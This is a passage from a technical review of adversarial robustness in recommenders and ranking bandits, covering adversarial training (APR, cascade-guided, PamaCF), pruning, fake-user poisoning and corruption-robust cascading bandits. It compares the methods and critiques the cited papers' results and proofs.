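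The penalty also distorts the scores. SlateQ learns from item values and choice probabilities that need to be accurate, and the penalty would push them towards whatever keeps the slate stable. One solution is to choose slates with a separate network and apply the penalty only there. Oikarinen and colleagues describe an earlier Q-learning method, RS-DQN, that uses separate networks for choosing actions and learning values, but its clean returns were poor in their comparison. On RoadRunner it scored 12,107, against 43,390 for ordinary Q-learning.

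The platform with two slots and items x, y and z shows how the penalty might behave. For a user who looks like type 1, the true scores are 40 for x, 12 for z and 0 for y. Suppose training can set each score freely, with a loss equal to the squared error. The penalty lowers x's score and raises y's by λ/2 each, because showing x and z to this user would be wrong if the user were really type 2. Once λ exceeds 24, y overtakes z and everyone sees x and y, the hedge that worked best earlier. But if training starts with everyone seeing x and y, the penalty keeps that slate in place for any λ above 12. Between 12 and 24, the outcome depends on where training starts, so two runs with the same λ could produce different recommenders.

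### Weights and floors on the two-slot platform

On the same platform, choosing a weight differs from choosing a floor even when the designer can calculate both returns exactly. The personalised policy earns 7.43 on clean data and 3.00 under attack, while the hedge earns 6.67 in both cases.

Suppose the designer gives attacked return a weight w and clean return a weight 1 − w. The personalised policy then scores 7.43 − 4.43w and the hedge always scores 6.67. They tie at

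w = (7.43 − 6.67)/4.43 ≈ 0.172

Below this weight the personalised policy is best, and above it the hedging policy is best. The weight also equals the share of attacked sessions at which the two policies earn the same on average. The platform earns more by personalising if the attacker hits 5% of sessions, and more by hedging if the attacker hits 30%.

Now suppose the designer wants an attacked return of at least 5 and otherwise as much clean return as possible. The personalised policy falls short and the hedge does more than necessary. The best solution shows x and y in a random 54.5% of sessions and personalises the rest:

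| Policy | Clean return | Attacked return |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised | 7.43 | 3.00 |
| Mixture, 54.5% hedged | 7.01 | 5.00 |
| x and y for everyone | 6.67 | 6.67 |

The mixture lowers clean return by 6%, compared with 10% for the full hedge. It meets the floor only on average, because an attacked user who receives a personalised slate still has a return of 3.00.

No weight reliably selects this mixture. Moving a session from the personalised policy to the hedge always loses the same clean return and gains the same attacked return, so if one move is worthwhile at a given weight, all of them are. At exactly w = 0.172, every mixture has the same score, so the weighted sum does not favour 54.5% over any other share.

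Even without ties, a weighted sum can miss a policy. For example, the platform might have another fixed policy with a clean return of 7.05 and an attacked return of 4.50. Neither original policy beats it on both returns, so it is on the Pareto front if mixtures are not allowed. But a mixture of the originals with the same attacked return would earn 7.12 on clean data. The new policy is therefore below the line between the two originals, and at every weight, one of them scores higher. With a floor of 4.50 on attacked return and no mixing, the new policy would be the best choice.

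Stating the goal as a floor does not remove this difficulty from training, because methods like Andam and colleagues' still maximise a weighted sum at each moment. On this platform, clean return plus λ times attacked return is higher for the personalised policy when λ is below about 0.208 and higher for the hedge when λ is above it (the same threshold as before, since 0.172/0.828 ≈ 0.208). λ rises under the personalised policy, which misses the floor by 2, and falls under the hedge, which exceeds it by 1.67. If the policy responds immediately, training switches back and forth and spends 2/(2 + 1.67) = 54.5% of its time on the hedge. Because the right mixture exists only as an average over training, a platform that deployed the last version would get one extreme or the other. To get the mixture, it would need to keep both policies and choose between them at random.

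### Pruning the network

Another way to trade clean return for protection is pruning, which sets some of a network's weights to zero, usually the smallest. Engineers mostly use it to reduce the computation needed to run a network. Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) prove in *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness* that it also lowers an upper limit on the gap between clean and worst-case return.

The proof builds on the SA-Reg limit. How far a false state can change a network's output depends on the size of the weights in each layer. Multiplying a measure of size for each layer gives a number L̃ such that a shift of ε in the state changes the output by at most L̃ε. The gap is then at most

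α · c · L̃ · ε

where c is a constant that depends on the type of policy. Setting a weight to zero can never increase L̃, so it can never raise this limit. Pedley and colleagues use Zhang and colleagues' original value for α, which Andam and colleagues found to be slightly too small. The correct value is 1% larger at γ = 0.99 and 19% larger at γ = 0.8, but this makes no difference to the argument about pruning.

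The paper's title overstates the theorem, because the limit on sensitivity, L̃, can fall while the actual sensitivity rises. Suppose a network adds an input along one path and subtracts it along another, so the input has no effect on the output. Pruning one path reduces L̃ from 2 to about 1.41, but the output now changes by as much as the input does.

A smaller gap between clean and attacked return can also come from a worse policy, as it would if pruning removed every weight. Pedley and colleagues account for this by bounding how far a pruned agent under attack can fall short of any reference policy running on clean data. The bound is the sum of the original agent's shortfall without an attack, the return that pruning might lose, and the pruned agent's remaining gap. More pruning tends to raise the second term and lowers the third, so an intermediate amount may be best.

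They tested this on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, pruning agents gradually while training them with SA-Reg. For each method of pruning, they picked the "sweet spot" with the highest average of clean and attacked return, after dividing both by those of an unpruned SA-Reg agent. When they removed the smallest weights, the results were:

| Task | Weights removed | Clean return | Lowest attacked return |
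|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 30% | 1.00 | 1.63 |
| Walker2d | 70% | 1.33 | 1.09 |
| HalfCheetah | 90% | 1.02 | 1.24 |

A value of 1.00 means no change from the unpruned agent. On these figures, pruning improved protection without reducing clean return. But the sweet spots, or best amounts of pruning, were chosen using the same returns that the table reports, so they may look better than they would in a fresh test. They also vary widely, and the description of Walker2d, where protection "collapses past 50%", is hard to reconcile with a sweet spot of 70%.

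The results for the worst training runs are less encouraging. Pedley and colleagues trained five agents per setting and also reported the worst of the five, averaged across attacks. With the smallest weights removed, the worst agent's score relative to the unpruned baseline was 0.92 on Hopper, 0.53 on Walker2d and 1.00 on HalfCheetah. Across all four pruning methods and three tasks, seven of the twelve relative scores were below 1, and the lowest was 0.22. Pedley and colleagues present these scores as evidence that the gains do not depend on lucky runs, but the scores suggest that they do, especially on Walker2d.

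The experiments cover only small networks that control simulated robots. The theorem applies to policies that sample actions from a normal or categorical distribution, so it does not directly cover a top-k slate. Pruning should still help by limiting L, the rate at which item scores can change with the user state. However, a slate's safe perturbation budget is m/(2L), where m is the score gap between the last item included and the first one left out. If pruning halved every score, it would halve both m and L, and the same number of fake clicks could still change the slate.

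## What adversarial training does to recommendation accuracy

Simulated robots trained to withstand attacks usually lost some return when not under attack, but similar training has often made recommenders more accurate on clean data. The two findings are hard to compare because nearly all of these recommenders only predict which items a user will choose and do not use reinforcement learning. Researchers judge them by the accuracy of a ranked list instead of long-term return, usually with NDCG, the hit ratio and recall (the share of a user's later choices that appear in the list). A slate agent still needs such predictions to estimate each item's appeal and to summarise a user's history.

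### Adversarial personalised ranking

This line of work began when He, He and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Personalized Ranking for Recommendation*, attacked matrix factorisation, a standard recommender. It learns an embedding p for each user and q for each item, and scores an item by the inner product p·q. The usual training method, Bayesian personalised ranking (BPR), pairs an item i that the user consumed with a random item j that the user did not. It then minimises

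−ln σ(s), where s = p·(qᵢ − qⱼ)

Here, s is the margin between the two scores, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The loss is small when the consumed item scores well above the other.

Because the model's inputs are discrete ID numbers, He and colleagues perturbed the embeddings. Their method, adversarial personalised ranking (APR), works as follows:

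1. Train with BPR until accuracy stops improving.
2. Draw a user, a consumed item and an unconsumed item.
3. Shift each of the three embeddings by a distance ε in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
4. Update the original embeddings to reduce the BPR loss on them plus λ times the BPR loss on the shifted ones.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until accuracy on held-out data stops improving.

Write d for qᵢ − qⱼ, θ for the angle between p and d, and ‖·‖ for the length of a vector. Step 3 then changes the margin from s to

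s − ε(2‖p‖ + ‖d‖) + 2ε² cos θ

Suppose p and d both have length 4 and the angle between them is 60°, so the margin s is 8. The size of a BPR update is proportional to 1 − σ(s), which is 0.0003 for this pair. With ε = 0.5, the perturbed margin is 2.25 and the same factor is 0.095, almost 300 times as large. APR therefore keeps widening margins after ordinary BPR has nearly stopped.

He and colleagues tested APR on three datasets with ε = 0.5 and λ = 1. The attack in the table shifts the finished model's embeddings by the same ε:

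| Dataset | Clean NDCG, BPR | Clean NDCG, APR | Change under attack, BPR | Change under attack, APR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp (businesses) | 0.0420 | 0.0465 | −22.1% | −4.7% |
| Pinterest (images) | 0.0886 | 0.0938 | −9.5% | −2.6% |
| Gowalla (places visited) | 0.1878 | 0.2212 | −26.3% | −2.9% |

Adversarial training improved accuracy on unperturbed data by an average of 11.2% across all the accuracy measures. Longer training does not explain the gain, since continuing with BPR for the same number of epochs (passes through the data) brought little improvement. The gain put a simple model ahead of NeuMF, a neural recommender that was among the best in 2018, by 2.9% on average.

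The results under attack are harder to interpret, because part of the apparent protection may come from longer embeddings. Doubling every embedding would quadruple every score and leave all rankings unchanged, but a shift of fixed length would then do less harm. He et al. found that embeddings did grow longer under APR. They point out that growth alone could not improve accuracy on new data, so APR must also have done something else useful. Their attack takes a single gradient step. *Multi-Step Adversarial Perturbations on Recommender Systems Embeddings* (2020) extends it to several steps, which would give a harder test.

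### Replaced items in a user's history

In *Towards More Robust and Accurate Sequential Recommendation with Cascade-guided Adversarial Training*, Tan, Heinecke and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem of scale by replacing real items in users' histories. Their recommenders compute the user embedding from the history, as a slate agent does, so this experiment comes closer than the others to simulating a false user state.

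Tan and colleagues first looked at which items in a history matter most. With SASRec, an attention-based recommender, replacing the first or middle item of a history in Amazon's Video data lowered accuracy by less than 3%, while replacing the last item lowered NDCG by 23.6%. They attribute this partly to training, in which the model learns to predict each item from those before it, so an early item is used in many predictions and the latest ones in few.

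Cascade-guided training compensates by perturbing late items more. It gives each interaction a cascade value C, which counts the predictions it influences during training, and divides the perturbation by C. In a history of 50 items that no other user has consumed, the first item has C = 50 and the last has C = 1, so the last receives 50 times the perturbation. The training loss has three parts:

- the ordinary prediction loss
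- the distance between the user embeddings computed from the original history and the perturbed one
- a loss like APR's, which perturbs the finished user embedding and the item embeddings.

Tan and colleagues trained each recommender normally for 500 epochs, then adversarially for another 100. The table shows the change in clean NDCG relative to ordinary training, for SASRec and for GRU4Rec, which uses a recurrent network. "APR-style" training leaves out the perturbed histories.

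| Dataset | Interactions per user | SASRec, APR-style | SASRec, cascade | GRU4Rec, APR-style | GRU4Rec, cascade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 164 | +11.0% | +13.8% | +7.7% | +8.4% |
| Video | 10 | +25.4% | +37.4% | +13.1% | +17.6% |
| Beauty | 9 | +19.3% | +21.2% | +26.3% | +30.7% |
| Clothing | 7 | −15.9% | +21.6% | −2.8% | +15.3% |

The robustness test replaced up to five of the latest items with harmful ones found using gradients. On the three Amazon datasets, where five items is at least half of an average history, SASRec with cascade-guided training and five false items was still more accurate than ordinary SASRec with the genuine history. However, the replacements had to resemble the originals, so a false history still reflected much of the user's taste. An attacker who could insert any item might do more harm.

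*PACT* (2026) also trains on realistic falsifications, using news articles rewritten to promote them. It teaches a recommender to score the original and rewritten versions similarly. Across three attacks and three recommenders, it reduced the exposure of promoted articles more than two rival defences did, even though the test articles were rewritten by language models not used in training. The attacker falsifies the item rather than the user state, so the result is limited evidence about false user states.

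### Fake users and perturbations of different sizes

A uniform ε may be too small for some users and too large for others. *Improving the Shortest Plank* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2024) and *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) each propose a way to vary ε by user. Kaike Zhang led both papers; a different team introduced the state-adversarial MDP. In both papers, attackers poison the training data with fake users to promote five chosen items.

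*Improving the Shortest Plank* presents vulnerability-aware training (VAT). Zhang and colleagues found that an attack affects only a minority of users, who tend to be those whose choices the model already fits well. A model that fits a user closely also learns the false patterns that link the user to the item the attack promotes. VAT is therefore meant to perturb well-fitted users more. The printed formula does the opposite, presumably because of a misprint. Under it, a user with half the average loss gets 12% of the maximum perturbation, and a user with one and a half times the average loss gets 88%.

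The other method, PamaCF (personalised magnitude adversarial collaborative filtering), sets each perturbation's size by the length of the user's embedding, up to a maximum of ρ. A user whose embedding is twice the average length gets a perturbation of 0.73ρ, and one whose embedding is half the average length gets 0.38ρ. The two rules may often agree, since longer embeddings tend to produce wider margins and so lower losses.

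The next table gives results for matrix factorisation on Gowalla. Each cell shows recall in the top 20, then the percentage of users with a promoted item in their top 50, averaged over the five promoted items. In the random attack, fake users consume the promoted items and random others. In the bandwagon attack, they also consume popular ones. The DP and Rev attacks optimise the fake histories.

| Attack | No defence | APR | VAT | PamaCF |
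|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.35 / 0 | 13.06 / 0 | 13.42 / 0 | 13.48 / 0 |
| Random | 11.31 / 0.148 | 12.93 / 0.201 | 13.29 / 0.121 | 13.37 / 0.070 |
| Bandwagon | 11.24 / 0.120 | 12.90 / 0.184 | 13.29 / 0.101 | 13.35 / 0.064 |
| DP | 10.72 / 0.201 | 12.95 / 0.034 | 13.40 / 0.028 | 13.44 / 0.021 |
| Rev | 10.70 / 0.246 | 13.13 / 0.261 | 13.54 / 0.103 | 13.61 / 0.079 |

These attacks barely changed overall accuracy, and even the most successful one got a given promoted item shown to only about one user in 400. Accuracy under such an attack is therefore a poor measure of protection. APR raised recall by 15% without an attack, but three of the four attacks succeeded more often against it than against no defence, though these differences are about as large as the variation between runs. On MIND, a news-reading dataset, the increase in attack success was clearer, with the random attack's success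 rate rising from 0.032% to 0.083%.

SharpCF, a variant of APR from *Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Free* (2023), had an even wider gap between accuracy and protection. In the same Gowalla tests, it raised clean recall by 16%, but all four attacks succeeded 38% to 51% more often than with no defence. A gain in accuracy is therefore not evidence that a recommender has become harder to manipulate.

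The two 2024 papers report the same figures for the undefended model and for APR, so they count as one test of APR. Their NDCG figures also need care. Without a defence, NDCG on Gowalla was 7.16 on clean data but 8.19 under the Rev attack, although recall fell. Fake users are unlikely to improve a ranking by 14%, so the clean baseline was probably poorly trained or tuned. With LightGCN, a recommender that averages embeddings over a network of users and items, undefended NDCG was 8.27 on clean data and 10.10 under the DP attack. PamaCF improved on the undefended model by 24% on clean data but by only 1% under the attack. Recall varies less between conditions, so it is a safer guide, and PamaCF improved LightGCN's recall on clean data by 5%.

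### Why accuracy can rise

The most common explanation is regularisation, meaning any change to training that discourages a model from fitting accidents in its data. The model in He et al. described each Yelp user with an embedding of 64 numbers, although the average user had only 28 recorded interactions. Some of those interactions were probably chance visits, which a model with that many numbers per user can memorise. APR shifts the embeddings during training, so a solution that depends on their exact values does badly. This favours patterns that many users share.

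Several results fit this account. He and colleagues found smaller gains for models with shorter embeddings, which have less capacity to memorise. On Pinterest, continued training with BPR began to lower the hit ratio, a common sign of overfitting. APR's gain in clean recall with matrix factorisation was also largest where users had the fewest interactions:

| Dataset | Interactions per user | Recall, no defence | Recall, APR | Gain |
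|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowalla | 34 | 11.35 | 13.06 | 15% |
| Yelp2018 | 49 | 3.76 | 4.09 | 9% |
| MIND | 146 | 1.20 | 1.22 | 1% |

An agent in a robot simulator has less to gain from regularisation because it generates new experience after every update. RADIAL's larger drop in clean performance on the game levels used for training fits this explanation. But the training methods also differ, since APR always keeps the ordinary loss and starts from a trained model, while the robots whose clean performance dropped most trained without a clean-return term.

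Zhang and colleagues offer a theory of the clean gain, using a model in which each user either likes a single item (r = 1) or dislikes it (r = −1). The recommender predicts r from the sign of the inner product of the user embedding u and the item embedding v. They prove that after ordinary training, one more epoch with perturbations leaves a lower error than one more epoch without, provided that ε is below a limit and the users' embeddings are not too noisy. The proof covers both clean and poisoned data. One can see the reason in the update for a single user. With learning rate η, an ordinary step is

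u ← u + ηrv

and the adversarial step works out to

u ← (1 − ηλε/‖u‖)u + η(1 + λ)rv

The perturbation acts as a form of regularisation by shortening the old embedding by a fixed amount, ηλε, which gives more weight to the new evidence. But the new evidence also counts 1 + λ times as much, even without a perturbation (ε = 0). Part of the proved advantage therefore comes from a larger learning rate, which ordinary training could also use.

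The theory also gives a limit on ε for each user. If ε exceeds ‖u‖/(ηλ), the factor in front of u becomes negative and the step reverses what the model had learned. This explains why users with longer embeddings might tolerate larger perturbations, but the limit is far too high in practice. For an embedding of length 1, with η = 0.01 and λ = 1, the limit is 100, whereas He and colleagues saw accuracy collapse when ε went much above 1.

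APR's margin formula suggests a tighter limit. In the earlier example, p and d had length 4 and the margin stayed positive. If both have length 2, the original margin is 2 and the same ε = 0.5 reduces it to −0.75. The perturbation then puts the wrong item first, and training goes toward correcting an error that the model did not make. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in five Gowalla users. Recommendation accuracy rose with ε up to a point that differed for each user, then fell sharply.

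### Where accuracy fell

APR-style training made SASRec less accurate on Clothing, the sparsest of Tan and colleagues' datasets. The number of users whose next purchase appeared in its top ten fell from about 725 to 607. Sparse data alone is therefore not enough to produce a gain. Perturbing only the histories raised NDCG by 20% on the same data, so some regularisation did help, and the loss must have come from where the perturbation acted or from its size. Tan and colleagues used ε = 10 on every dataset. A smaller value might have suited Clothing better, but they report no such test. With cascade-guided training on other data, accuracy began to fall only when ε exceeded 30.

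APR also did worse than no defence in some tests with LightGCN. Under the Rev attack, its NDCG was 9.53, against 10.25 for the undefended model. LightGCN's averaging already smooths the embeddings, so it probably overfits less than matrix factorisation and has less to gain from APR.

Visual place recognition, which identifies where a photograph was taken by ranking stored images, offers a contrast from outside recommendation. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) starts with two trained models, SuperVLAD and BoQ. After three epochs of plain adversarial training, the top match was correct for fewer unattacked photographs, with accuracy down 9.5 percentage points for SuperVLAD and 6.9 for BoQ. Starting from a trained model is therefore not enough to prevent a loss. A gentler method kept the loss below 5 points and matched 47.3% and 55.3%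 of attacked photographs correctly, compared with none for the original models. Plain training eventually reached 56.1% and 58.3%, but lost roughly three times as much accuracy on unattacked photographs.

Recommenders can face a trade-off between accuracy and robustness even when adversarial training has made them more accurate overall. *Band Together* (2026) studies attacks that promote items after training, in recommenders that use several kinds of item data, such as images and text. Across different strengths of adversarial training, the more accurate versions were usually easier to manipulate. This is compatible with APR's accuracy gains on unattacked data. As the perturbation size ε grows from zero, accuracy can first rise because the model overfits less, and then fall as the perturbations obscure real preferences. If protection is still improving when accuracy peaks, any further protection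 reduces accuracy.

The loss of accuracy is also best measured from the peak, because a defended recommender may beat a poorly regularised one and still be less accurate than the platform could achieve without any defence. In Zhang and colleagues' case studies of individual users, an unaffected user kept good recommendations at ε = 0.2, but a vulnerable user still saw the promoted item. Raising ε to 0.7 protected the vulnerable user but made the other user's recommendations worse.

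### Popular and niche items

Average accuracy can also hide a shift towards popular items. In BPR, an item's score rises when it is the consumed item in a pair and falls when it is the randomly drawn one. Popular items are consumed far more often, but all items are drawn about equally often. APR adds a second set of updates with the same imbalance and keeps them large after BPR's updates have shrunk. One would therefore expect APR to raise the scores of popular items and lower those of niche ones, at least when a few items receive most of the clicks. NDCG and the hit ratio might even improve, because popular items are often correct guesses. The recommender would also look more robust, as in the earlier example where every user saw the same ten popular items.

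Adversarial training can avoid this effect if a designer aims it at the groups the model serves worst. *Automatic Feature Fairness in Recommendation via Adversaries* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2023) uses perturbations to balance accuracy across groups of users and items with different features, and reports better overall accuracy as well. Measuring a slate recommender's accuracy separately for popular and niche items would show whether a gain from adversarial training came at the expense of either group.

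### From ranking accuracy to slates

Whether adversarial training would help or hurt a slate agent probably depends on where its data come from. An agent that learns from a fixed log has few observations per user, as these recommenders do, and long-term rewards are even rarer. Regularisation could help it estimate both appeals and item values. An agent that trains in a simulator can collect more data, so the results from robots may be a better guide for it.

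Even a real gain in ranking accuracy might not raise a slate's value. SlateQ needs appeals that give correct choice probabilities, whereas NDCG depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the appeal of an item is the exponential of its score, and two items compete for one place:

| Item | Score | Appeal | Item value | Appeal × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g | 1 | 2.72 | 1 | 2.72 |
| h | 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

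If choosing nothing has an appeal of 1, a top-k recommender correctly shows h, which is worth 4/2 = 2, rather than g, which is worth only 2.72/3.72 = 0.73. Suppose adversarial training lengthens the embeddings and doubles every score. The order of the scores is the same, so NDCG does not change, but g's predicted appeal rises to 7.39 and the recommender shows g instead. Users' actual preferences have not changed, so the slate's value falls from 2 to 0.73, a 63% loss without any attack. A platform could avoid this by rescaling the scores after training until the predicted choice probabilities match those in genuine click data.

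## The cost of tolerating false clicks in ranked lists

Experiments can show that a defence lowered performance on clean data, but not whether a better defence would have avoided the drop. The cascading bandit, a simpler kind of recommender, allows a more definite answer because theorists know the smallest loss that any such learner can achieve on clean data. One can then compare a robust learner's loss with that limit.

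### Regret and the corruption budget

A cascading bandit shows each visitor a slate of k items from a catalogue of n. Visitors follow the cascade model, clicking the first item from the top that appeals to them. Item i appeals with a probability μᵢ that is the same for every visitor and unknown to the learner. A click shows that the visitor rejected the items above it, but reveals nothing about the items below. The probability of a click somewhere on the slate is

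1 − Π(1 − μᵢ)

where the product runs over the items on the slate. The best slate therefore contains the k items with the highest μ, in any order.

Regret is the expected number of clicks the learner loses over T visitors, compared with always showing the best slate. Suppose a slate has two places, to be filled from three items with click probabilities of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The best slate gets a click 44% of the time. Replacing the 0.2 item with the 0.1 item reduces this to 37%, so each mistake of this kind adds 0.07 to the regret.

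Some regret is unavoidable, because the learner has to try items to find out how good they are. Let Δᵢ be the gap between item i and the worst item on the best slate. Telling the two apart takes about log T/Δᵢ² observations, and each costs at most Δᵢ clicks. Summing over the items outside the best slate gives

Σ log T/Δᵢ

This is the best possible rate on honest clicks, apart from constant factors. With a million visitors and a gap of 0.1, it comes to about 138 lost clicks per item.

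*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) added an attacker with a total budget C to bandits that show one item at a time. In the cascading version, each falsified visit uses one unit of C, no matter how many items' feedback the attacker changes, so C is the maximum number of falsified visits. Regret still counts only real visitors' preferences.

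This attack is more like poisoning training histories than perturbing a user state, because the attacker falsifies the data from which the bandit learns. This kind of bandit has no user state, and its slates do not affect later visitors, so there is no long-term return. Clean regret, the regret when C = 0, therefore replaces clean return, and the harm a defence does to clean performance is the regret it adds on honest clicks.

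Random errors are easier to tolerate than an attacker's, because an attacker can choose which items to harm and when. Kaluguri and Karamchandani (2026) show in *Cascading Bandits with Noisy Observations* that if every item's feedback is wrong at the same rates, ranking items by observed success still gives the right order. For this case they prove regret of order (n − k) log T, which is the best possible.

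### Why a few false clicks can do lasting damage

CascadeUCB, a standard learner for this problem, scores each item optimistically by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its observed click rate. For example, the bonus can be √(2 log t/N) after t visits and N observations of the item. The learner then shows the k items with the highest scores.

*Learning Product Rankings Robust to Fake Users* (Golrezaei, Manshadi and colleagues, 2020) explains why a learner that ranks items by their clicks is fragile. The learner can recover when false clicks make a bad item look good, because it shows the item and observes that real visitors ignore it. But if missing clicks make a good item look bad, the learner stops showing it and gets no evidence to correct the mistake.

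In their example, visitors look only at the top product. All of them would click product 1, and half would click product 2. Fake users click nothing for the first 2 log² T visits, then click only product 2 for another 2 log² T visits. With a million visitors, this takes about 760 fake users. By then the learner has observed product 1 about 190 times without a click. With the bonus above, product 1's score is still only 0.38 when the millionth visitor arrives, so product 2 stays on top with its real click rate of 0.5. The platform loses almost half a million clicks.

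Two papers from 2023 show that the problem is general. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Click Feedback* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) proves that an attacker can make CascadeUCB show a chosen item to all but about log T of T visitors by falsifying a number of clicks that grows only like log T. *Adversarial Attacks on Online Learning to Rank with Stochastic Click Models* (Wang, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2023) presents attacks on several other rankers in which the number of falsified clicks is also a vanishing share of T. Some of these rankers work by elimination, permanently demoting items that look worse than others.

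No defence can remove the damage entirely. For one-item slates, Lykouris and colleagues proved that a learner with the best clean rate must sometimes lose a number of clicks proportional to C. An ideal robust learner would therefore have clean regret of Σ log T/Δᵢ and lose about C more under attack.

### CascadeRAC: several learners in parallel

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions*, present their work as the first on robust cascading bandits, although Golrezaei and colleagues had already studied a version in which visitors may also leave partway down the list. Xie and colleagues' main method, CascadeRAC, does not need to know C. It runs about log₂ T copies of an elimination learner and handles each visit as follows:

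1. Pick a copy at random. Copy ℓ has probability 2^(−ℓ), and copy 1 also gets the small remainder.
2. Fill the slate from the top. Each place goes to the item that this copy has observed least, among those it has not ruled out for that place.
3. Observe the click and update this copy's click rates for the items the visitor examined.
4. Rule an item out of place j once j other items are clearly better, even allowing for uncertainty and some false clicks.
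5. Rule the item out in all lower-numbered copies too.

High-numbered copies learn slowly but receive few false visits. If 1,000 of a million visits are false, copy 10 handles about one visit in 1,024 and so receives about one false visit on average. Its confidence intervals are wide enough to cover the error, and its eliminations eventually correct the faster copies' mistakes.

The same design learns inefficiently when all clicks are genuine, because each copy estimates click rates only from its own visits. With a million visitors, 20 copies may have to learn the same rates separately, which adds a logarithmic factor to the clean regret. The bound also has an extra factor of k, but that may come partly from the proof, which adds up the possible losses for each position separately.

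If the platform knows C, two copies of the learner are enough, a version Xie and colleagues call CascadeRKC. One copy is fast and unprotected, and the other is cautious and runs with probability 1/C. For one-item slates, Lykouris and colleagues proved that a two-copy learner matches the best rate possible without false clicks, up to a constant factor. The extra logarithm in this design therefore comes from not knowing how many clicks might be false.

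Golrezaei and colleagues' method for a known number of fake users, F, is even simpler. It widens every confidence interval in proportion to F and has regret of order log T + F when the gaps are not too small. However, the intervals are just as wide when no fake users arrive, so a platform that overestimates F explores longer than necessary.

### M²UCB-V: one robust estimate from all the clicks

Ghaffari, Sitaraman and colleagues (2025), in *Online Learning to Rank under Corruption*, keep the optimistic learner but replace its average click rate with an estimate that false clicks can't easily move. For a known C, their method works as follows:

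1. Collect at least 10C observations of every item, so that no more than a tenth are false.
2. Divide each item's observations into blocks at random and take the median of each block, which is 1 if most visitors in it clicked and 0 otherwise. False observations rarely make up half a block.
3. Average the medians to get the share of blocks with mostly clicks.
4. Convert this share into a click rate. In blocks of five, for example, an item with a click rate of 20% gets mostly clicks 5.8% of the time, so a share of 5.8% becomes an estimate of 20%.
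5. Add a bonus for uncertainty, which is smaller for items with click rates near 0 or 1, and show the k items with the highest totals.

When C is unknown, the full method, M²UCB-V, runs versions for C = 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, and drops those that do clearly worse than the best one. Unlike CascadeRAC's copies, these versions all learn from the same clicks. This sharing is meant to remove the performance loss when no clicks are false, because the method no longer has to collect genuine clicks separately for each value of C.

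The table gives the regret bounds that Ghaffari and colleagues report, without constant factors. The sums run over the items outside the best slate, and Δ is the smallest gap. CascadeUCB-V is an optimistic learner with no defence against false clicks. CascadeCBARBAR is their adaptation of an older robust method that updates its estimates only at the end of long periods.

| Learner | Clean regret | Added by corruption |
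|---|---|---|
| CascadeUCB-V | Σ log T/Δᵢ | no guarantee |
| CascadeRAC | k log(nT) · Σ log T/Δᵢ | C · kn log²(nT) · Σ 1/Δᵢ |
| CascadeCBARBAR | k²n log² T/Δ | kC |
| M²UCB-V | n log T/Δ | nC |

Without an attack, CascadeRAC's bound is about 168 times the best possible rate for 10 places, 500 items and 40,000 visitors. Under attack, C multiplies the other terms, so the bound grows more with each false visit when items are hard to tell apart. In M²UCB-V's bound, an attack only adds nC, regardless of the gaps between items. Without an attack, this bound matches the best possible rate when the gaps are similar in size, though the theorem for unknown C leaves out a constant of about 440,000.

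The proof for M²UCB-V also has a serious gap. Ghaffari and colleagues treat two quantities in the bonus as constants, but both depend on the block size, which grows with the number of observations. For an item with a click rate of 20%, one of them grows faster than T³, which makes the bound worthless.

The estimate has the same problem. With 1,000 observations of an item, the proof requires blocks of just over 100. If the item has a 20% click rate, the chance that most visitors in such a block click it is less than one in a billion, so every median is 0 and so is the estimated click rate. An item with a 10% click rate gets the same estimate, so the learner can't rank the two. Smaller blocks would help, but the proof would no longer guarantee protection. The two-copy result for one-item slates is therefore firmer evidence that robustness need not worsen the clean rate.

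### What the experiments found

Xie and colleagues tested their methods on 500 synthetic items, with five places per slate and a million visitors, and on MovieLens with two million. The attacker erased clicks on every item except the least attractive one in 10% of visits. These were either spread over the whole run in regular bursts or all at the start. The table shows total regret in thousands of clicks:

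| Learner | Synthetic, spread out | Synthetic, at the start | MovieLens, spread out | MovieLens, at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CascadeRKC (knows C) | 2.5 | 68.9 | 4.2 | 24.3 |
| CascadeRAC | 4.9 | 72.5 | 51.2 | 66.3 |
| CascadeUCB | 23.3 | 134.5 | 208.5 | 114.8 |
| CascadeUCB-V | 27.3 | 89.6 | 403.2 | 314.9 |
| RBA | 31.3 | 81.4 | 89.0 | 92.2 |

RBA is an older ranking algorithm that does not assume most clicks are genuine. It resists attacks in theory, but when there are no false clicks, its regret over T rounds grows like √T instead of log T.

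On the synthetic data, where the best slate gets a click from about 97% of visitors, CascadeRKC lost about 0.3% of the possible clicks when the attack was spread out, and CascadeUCB lost 2.4%. Moving the same number of false visits to the start raised CascadeRKC's regret 28-fold, so the number of false visits, C, is by itself a poor guide to the damage. Knowing C halved the regret in the spread-out synthetic test and cut it by a factor of 12 on MovieLens.

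None of these tests used only honest clicks. Ghaffari and colleagues did test learners on honest clicks alone, using 529 Philadelphia pizza restaurants from Yelp, 500 films from MovieLens and 500 artists from LastFM. The slates had ten places, and there were 40,000 visits. M²UCB-V was among the best learners, and FTRL, which is designed for both honest and adversarial data, also did very well. CascadeRAC was the worst on all three datasets.

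The attacker then inverted all feedback from the first 5% to 25% of visits. FTRL's regret rose steeply even at 5% corruption, and FTRL was the worst learner at higher levels. M²UCB-V was best at every level on Yelp and MovieLens. On LastFM, it was best up to 15%, but CascadeRAC was slightly better from 20%. In a set of runs that Ghaffari and colleagues call representative, M²UCB-V's regret was 97% lower than CascadeUCB-V's and 92% lower than CascadeRAC's.

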